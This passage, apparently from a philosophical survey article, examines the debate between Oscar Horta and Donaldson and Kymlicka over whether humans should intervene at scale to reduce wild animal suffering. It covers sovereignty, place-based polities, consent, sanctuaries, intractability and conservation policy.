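Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, argues that the sovereignty model fits the interests of wild animals poorly and stretches the concept of sovereignty beyond recognition. His main objection is that the model obscures how much human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals. He proposes a new category, the wild animal protectorate, modeled on human protected states. He thinks it deals better with borders, political representation and international protection.

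*Zoopolis* already discusses protectorates as one of several complex forms of sovereignty, so the two proposals may be similar despite their different names. Hooley's term, "protectorate", makes it clearer that humans would do the protecting, and it doesn't require wild animals to have a government. It is less useful for deciding how much humans may intervene inside the border. A state that has taken responsibility for protecting the animals in a marsh needs a further argument for saving them from bulldozers but not from starvation.

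### Sharing a society and sharing a place

Donaldson and Kymlicka have since stopped using the word "sovereignty" to describe what they want for wild animals. In Meijer's interview *Doing Politics with Animals* (2025), Donaldson calls the term "perhaps unhelpful" because some readers thought they were defending the modern nation state. They still believe that animal societies have a right to govern themselves on a territory.

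*Animals and the Right to Politics* divides political communities, or polities, into two kinds. Members of a society-based polity, such as a wolf pack, share a social life and its rules, while members of a place-based polity share only a territory and may have very little to do with one another. Kymlicka said in a 2026 podcast interview, Hirtenfelder's *Animals and the Right to Politics with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka*, that the idea of a place-based polity was new to his work with Donaldson.

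*Political Animals* offers evidence for society-based polities that bears directly on Horta's demand for decision-makers. It describes a troop of olive baboons that lived under a strict hierarchy until tuberculosis killed its dominant males. The survivors, led by adult females, became more tolerant and cooperative. Young males who joined from other troops learned to behave this way too, and the behavior lasted after all the original survivors had died. Donaldson told Meijer that animals can act politically in this sense without thinking of their actions as political. The baboons experienced a different way of living, preferred it and maintained it through their own choices.

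Donaldson and Kymlicka give further examples in *Scale Political*. African savannah elephants live in families that belong to larger bond groups, which belong to clans. Matriarchs lead on the dry-season home range, while other rules and leaders may take over when the clans gather. Sperm whale societies can have up to 20,000 members. If these accounts are right, more animals may pass Horta's test than he thought. But he had already accepted that some animals live in societies with leaders, and baboons, elephants and whales are all social K-strategists.

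*Scale Political* uses the corridor of forest, lakes and wetlands between Algonquin Park in Ontario and the Adirondack mountains in New York State as its example of a place-based polity. Wolves, moose, deer, beavers and migrating birds all use the corridor. The members of such a polity need not cooperate closely, and some may eat others. Canada plans a high-speed railway across the corridor, and no single pack or flock could defend all of it. Donaldson and Kymlicka want the corridor to have political power of its own, so that any railway would have to leave the animals a way through. Donaldson suggested to Hirtenfelder that this might mean tunnels and overpasses.

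This answers part of Horta's objection. He was right that wolves and deer do not form a society, but Donaldson and Kymlicka's new category does not require them to. However, *Political Animals* describes a place-based polity as a region that several self-governing social groups share, and a frog living in the corridor belongs to no such group. *Scale Political* is about social animals and does not explain what self-government would mean for animals that are not social, which include most of the animals that concern Horta.

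The article also does not discuss natural suffering. It mentions predation only as one of the relations that animals in a shared place may have, and the interest it treats them as sharing is in protecting the land. This leaves open whether humans may help the animals on it. The idea of a place-based polity does not prevent a body with authority over the corridor from arranging to vaccinate or feed animals, as well as to reroute a railway. Donaldson and Kymlicka would want such a body to respond to what the animals accept or refuse. Kymlicka told Hirtenfelder that humans should attend to how animals say yes and no. Doing so is feasible with elephants but much harder with tadpoles.

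### Political equality

The political theorist Rainer Bauböck accepts that animals are social and political beings, and that states should not interfere with communities of wild animals, but he doubts that these communities can be the equals of states. In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, he explains that sovereign states have a right to be left alone and also make international law together, with equal standing as lawmakers even though their power is unequal. Wild animals could benefit from a treaty that protected their territory, but states would write the treaty and international institutions would monitor it.

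Bauböck finds place-based polities more promising because they do not depend on this kind of equality. He discusses them as a model for humans and liminal animals that share a territory. Political institutions assign the inhabitants rights and duties without claiming to represent a common will, because the inhabitants do not have one. This is close to Horta's view that nobody in a habitat decides for the whole.

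Bauböck thinks it would be "anthropocentric hubris" to recognise wild animals' self-determination only if the animals met human standards of equality and non-violence, and he warns that this condition would serve as an excuse for further oppression. Horta wants to intervene for the animals' own benefit, so the charge of oppression does not fit his proposal as it stands. However, Donaldson and Kymlicka's distrust of humans who want the animals' land would apply to his proposal too.

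## Whether large-scale help would wrong wild animals

Donaldson and Kymlicka would object to large-scale intervention even by humans who had no intention of taking the animals' land and only wanted the animals to live better. They think permanent management would wrong wild animals even if it kept them safe and fed. Horta thinks this contradicts what *Zoopolis* says about domesticated animals.

### Self-rule and dependence

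*Zoopolis* compares interference with animal sovereignty to the Nazi invasion of Poland and to interventions that open up markets or seize resources (p. 181). Horta answers that these interventions were wrong because the invaders meant to profit at the expense of the people they invaded. Humanitarian aid does not have that purpose, so the comparison gives no reason to oppose it. He seems right about Poland. The example of Japan governing Honduras supports Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument better, because Japan would be acting for the Hondurans' safety.

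Horta then asks whether wild animals lose something simply by not ruling their own lives. *Zoopolis* denies that domesticated animals do (p. 83). It holds that a dog that relies on people can live as well as an animal that relies on nobody, and it does not explain this by claiming that dogs lack some capacity that would make self-rule valuable to them. Horta concludes that self-rule can be valuable only instrumentally, for what it brings about, and not intrinsically, for its own sake. On this view, self-rule is worth nothing to an animal that starves under it, and if people may feed and protect a dog so that it lives well, they may do the same for a wild animal such as a frog.

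Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that dependence is not demeaning, since everyone depends on others at some time. They consider it wrong to treat individuals as dependent in matters where they can exercise meaningful autonomy, or to make them dependent, as humans did by domesticating animals. A sanctuary gives a farmed cow more freedom than it had before. The cow can choose its companions, decide how closely to live with people and learn to rely on them less. Donaldson and Kymlicka borrow a phrase from the disability movement and call this a "less restrictive environment". A sanctuary that kept out predators would be more restrictive for a wild animal than the place the animal came from.

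This answers the charge of inconsistency. It is wrong to force a wheelchair on somebody who can walk, even though using one is not demeaning. The reply also reveals a gap in Horta's inference. Even if sovereignty is purely a tool, as Donaldson and Kymlicka say, the interests it protects may include an animal's interest in directing its own life. Sovereignty could then be valuable even to an animal that would be safer without it.

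But the reply only applies to animals that can direct their own lives. Horta points out that predators and harsh environments also limit autonomy, and that an animal that dies just after birth never has any. Donaldson and Kymlicka largely concede this about r-strategists. Feeding a tadpole that would otherwise die within a week does not deprive it of an independent life.

Kymlicka gave GBS Schweiz another reason for caution, which holds even if self-rule has only instrumental value. He said people know quite a lot about how animals suffer but very little about what makes their lives go well, such as free movement, the company they choose and the challenges of living in the wild. If humans are poor judges of this, animals may do better when they make their own choices. This is a good argument about elephants, but it is much weaker for animals that die before making any choices.

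### Risk and consent

*Zoopolis* argues that removing danger would deprive wild animals of the challenges that make their lives worth living (p. 242), just as children have worse lives if their parents protect them from every risk. Horta replies that this depends on how likely they are to be harmed. People would take children out of a river full of crocodiles even if the children found swimming there thrilling, and he thinks most wild animals face comparable danger.

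What the rescuer can offer instead also matters. The children lose a swim and return to a life that suits them on the bank, whereas a wild animal might have to give up much of what it does all day. The interviewer from GBS Schweiz suggested to Kymlicka that human culture is a kind of managed zoo, which people are glad to live in, and that it would be speciesist to deny other animals the same benefit. Kymlicka answered that humans and domesticated animals can follow shared rules, so a welfare state can protect them without restricting their freedom much, but that wild animals would first have to change a great deal. He accepted that their descendants might be happy in a well-run zoo after many generations of domestication, but he would not sacrifice the animals alive now to get there. He wants people to ask whether these animals would give up their way of life for that protection.

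*Zoopolis* also objects to interventions that frustrate animals' preferences (p. 177). Horta gives the example of a stray dog that fights its rescuers. It wants them to go away because it fears they will hurt it, but it would accept their help if it understood what they were doing. He adds that no plausible account of informed preferences could allow people to feed one starving animal but forbid them to feed a starving population.

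Donaldson and Kymlicka call the dog a misleading example. People may hold a drunk back from a cliff or vaccinate a frightened child because the interference is brief and leaves the person free to live autonomously afterwards. Permanent management never gives that freedom back. Animals' resistance is also not always momentary panic, since some animals go on resisting after long periods of human management. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite the historian Jason Hribal, who documented escapes, attacks on humans, property damage and refusals to work among captive wild animals in zoos, circuses, aquariums and laboratories.

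Hribal's cases are good evidence against confining wild animals, but weaker evidence against other kinds of help. An elephant that attacks a circus trainer may be resisting captivity, exploitation or both, and might still accept food or medicine in its own habitat. Horta's point about scale is only partly right. A hungry deer has the same reason to want food whether people feed ten deer or ten thousand, but feeding ten thousand may require contraceptives and continual supervision, which the deer might not want. Horta would presumably reply that the deer would accept both if the alternative was starvation.

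In *Précis of Wild Animal Ethics*, Johannsen (2022) defends a collective duty to research and provide large-scale help. He allows coercive intervention for animals that are not competent and favours non-coercive help for those that are. This fits Donaldson and Kymlicka's view of paternalism quite well, since they object to overriding autonomy that an animal actually has. But both kinds of animal share habitats, and Donaldson and Kymlicka fear that saving one kind would deprive the other of its autonomy.

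### Zoos and sanctuaries

Donaldson and Kymlicka often say that large-scale intervention would turn nature into a zoo. Horta considers the comparison inaccurate, because zoos exploit animals for profit and the animals suffer there. The result he has in mind is more like the sanctuaries where, according to *Zoopolis*, domesticated animals can live wonderful lives.

Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that people could make the Belize barrier reef a marine sanctuary and keep out human exploitation and pollution. People might even find ways to help some of the reef's animals without undermining how those animals live. But to stop the animals from eating one another, people would have to put them in separate compartments. Similarly, people can protect songbirds' migration routes, but they cannot protect the songbirds from falcons without confining one or the other. Horta is right that the motive would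 differ from a zoo's, but the animals would be just as confined.

In *Interspecies Politics*, in a passage that Milburn quotes, Donaldson and Kymlicka list what people would have to do to prevent predation:

- separate predators from prey by force and confine each species to its own space
- stop prey from reproducing, by separating males from females, sterilising them or killing their young
- find other food for the predators
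- deal with the knock-on effects, for example by feeding scavengers

Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that large-scale help would violate wild animals' rights to mobility, association and bodily integrity. Individual animals hold these rights whether or not they belong to a sovereign community, so, as Milburn observes, the objection stands even if wild animals live in failed states. It is therefore harder for Horta to dismiss than the argument from sovereignty.

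Bruers, Davis and colleagues, who advocate intervention, propose using biotechnology to turn carnivorous species into herbivores in *Nature without Suffering*, with fertility control to relieve the extra pressure on vegetation. If that ever worked, predation would end without anyone having to fence lions off from gazelles. But humans would still be controlling animals' reproduction, and they would be replacing lions with a different kind of animal.

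The objection has less force against other kinds of help. Milburn notes that it mainly concerns protecting prey from predators, whereas many supporters of intervention focus on measures such as medical aid. People can use bait to vaccinate animals without moving them. Fertility control is a harder case because it interferes with animals' bodies and reproduction, but a temporary contraceptive does not confine an animal or separate it from its companions.

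Kymlicka's example of the tadpoles, in which giving frogs fewer young leaves other animals without food, suggests that even limited measures lead to further ones. To take an invented case, suppose that 1,000 deer enter the winter in a valley with food for 800, and that a disease kills 200 of them early on. If people vaccinate the herd, the 200 survive the disease, but about 200 deer starve instead. To prevent this, people would also have to use contraceptives so that only 800 deer entered the winter. The intervention might stop there, but wolves that eat fawns would then find fewer of them, and people might feel obliged to feed the wolves. How far one intervention leads to another depends on the species and the place. Kymlicka plausibly explains how it would happen with frogs, but his example does not show that every lasting intervention ends in a zoo.

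### Routine aid

Milburn thinks sovereignty can allow day-to-day aid. He considers the objection that help becomes disrespectful when it is routine rather than an occasional emergency measure, but he finds nothing in the purpose Donaldson and Kymlicka give sovereignty to imply this. He thinks people should avoid displacing animals or disrupting their relationships unless that is necessary to prevent the harms the aid is meant to address. He expects such aid to be difficult to design.

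That exception could be very large. Preventing starvation, for example, might require permanently controlling a population's births, which is what Donaldson and Kymlicka fear. Milburn's suggestion needs some limit on how much disruption a benefit can justify.

Milburn limits intervention against predators by distinguishing negative rights, such as the right not to be killed, from positive rights, such as a right to assistance. Even if a deer has a right to help, people may not shoot a wolf to save it, because the wolf has a right not to be shot. The wolf, like the stoats on Rabbit Isle, violates no right when it kills, so Milburn thinks any right to assistance the deer has is unlikely to outweigh the wolf's right to move about freely. People could still have a duty to provide some food and medical care. Horta might object that the deer suffers just as much whether or not anyone has violated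 its rights. He and Milburn would disagree less about helping a starving tadpole, because that need not involve restraining a predator.

### Whether intervention could work

In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka doubt that large-scale interventions can succeed (p. 182), but they also say that if fallibility were the only objection, "we could at least be starting with small-scale pilot projects" (p. 164). They think there are other objections, but Horta believes he has answered those, so he takes the remark about pilot projects as advice. He does not want humans to intervene on a massive scale now. He would put most effort into learning how to do it well, and meanwhile vaccinate animals, feed them in times of starvation and rescue them from accidents. He hopes this limited aid would also spread the idea that natural harms to animals matter.

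Horta adds that his proposal is no less feasible than the one in *Zoopolis*, which asks humans to stop all expansion into wild territory. Humans already intervene in nature on a vast scale through farming, fishing and mining, so he thinks the question is who should benefit. The comparison is fair with regard to political will, but Horta's proposal also requires knowledge that people lack. Nobody knows how to manage a river so that most young trout survive, whereas stopping expansion requires things people already know how to do, such as not building a road.

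Donaldson and Kymlicka question whether suffering in nature is preventable in the relevant sense. They argue that most people accept death as a fixed fact of human life and would think it wrong to pour resources into abolishing it while so many other tragedies and injustices are preventable. In their view, a theory of justice has to deal with humans as they are, and if humans became immortal, they would need a new one. Following the philosopher Simon Hailwood, Donaldson and Kymlicka say that predation among wild animals is likewise a tragedy to accept "as a parameter of their lives for the foreseeable future".

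The comparison with death does not fit Horta's argument very well. Donaldson and Kymlicka themselves say that people try to prevent early human deaths, and nearly all the deaths that trouble Horta are early. They could reply that a river where most young trout survived would no longer suit trout as they are, since trout lay thousands of eggs. But their conclusion covers only the foreseeable future, and Horta wants the research partly because it might change what people can foresee.

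Delon and Purves raise a more practical objection in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018). They accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it, but argue that ecosystems are so complex that nobody has reason to expect large-scale interventions to reduce suffering rather than increase it. They examine two proposals, editing the genes of prey to change how they reproduce and turning predators into herbivores, partly because supporters say neither requires continuous human interference. These are useful test cases here because they are meant to avoid the permanent management that Kymlicka rejects. Delon and Purves want researchers to develop models that predict how interventions affect biodiversity, ecosystems and animals' wellbeing before anyone goes ahead, which Horta could agree with.

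Sandler and Palmer report a similar worry that even a modest measure, such as a vaccination programme, may not improve welfare overall, because animals compete with and eat one another. Supporters of intervention respond that whole systems therefore need to change. Sandler and Palmer answer that such a change could hardly happen step by step, and that the result would resemble a large zoo. This is a problem for Horta's plan to begin with research and small projects, because success in one valley may be weak evidence of what would happen across a continent.

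Graham (2025) thinks critics apply this standard unevenly. People usually judge a health programme by its effects on the humans it is meant to help, but they expect a project for wild animals to account for its effects on millions of other species. Graham argues that wild animal welfare would not seem distinctively intractable if people judged both the same way. This is a good reply to anyone who singles out wild animals, but the effects of any intervention remain just as hard to predict.

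The environmental ethicist Tristan Katz also defends acting under uncertainty. In *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management* (2025), he argues that suffering in nature is so severe that the usual arguments for caution fail. He still favours caution, but because an irreversible change might prevent people from finding better ways to help later. He therefore recommends interventions whose risks are low relative to their benefits. On this reasoning, a contraceptive that wears off is a better place to start than an edited gene that spreads through a wild population. Katz developed his answer to the critics in *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), which sets out a precautionary approach to intervention.

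Even if nobody can improve wild animals' lives, that would not necessarily be a reason to leave nature as it is, either. Sandler and Palmer point out that if most of those lives are also bad, it seems to follow that fewer sentient wild animals would be better. The huge decline in wild vertebrates over the past fifty years would then look like a good thing. They take this as a reason to doubt the view that leads to it.

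### Conservation and present policy

Horta returned to the subject in *Animal Suffering in Nature: The Case for Intervention* (2017), published in *Environmental Ethics*. Sandler and Palmer cite it when they explain that a policy centred on wild animal welfare would require conservationists to reconsider the value of natural processes and of the diversity they produce. In *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics* (2018), Horta asked how far environmentalists and people concerned about wild animal suffering really disagree, and whether they could support some of the same measures.

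Measures to help wild animals already exist. Sandler and Palmer describe current proposals as relatively modest, and mention vaccination, fertility control and help for animals caught in extreme weather. The long-term aims are much more radical and include engineering r-strategists to have fewer offspring, but supporters generally accept that nobody could responsibly make such changes today. Katz argues that wildlife managers can meanwhile reduce natural suffering in ways that also serve conservation.

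Horta would therefore do many of the same things now as Donaldson and Kymlicka, from vaccinating animals to providing emergency food. Neither side would try to abolish predation at present. Donaldson and Kymlicka also want refuges for the many animals that human activity and infrastructure injure, and Horta's argument gives no reason to oppose them. The two sides would disagree about lasting fertility control and about research into redesigning ecosystems.

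One proposal that Sandler and Palmer discuss could divide Horta from Donaldson and Kymlicka sooner. Some advocates want to eliminate the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae feed on the flesh of living animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka would fight a new parasite that threatened to devastate an ecosystem, but wild animals in the Americas have long lived with the screwworm. Eliminating it would not require anyone to cage those animals or manage them afterwards, so the objection to zoos would not apply. If Donaldson and Kymlicka still opposed eliminating it, they would have to argue that an old parasite belongs to the natural circumstances that people should leave alone. Horta would mainly want to know whether eliminating the screwworm caused more suffering elsewhere.
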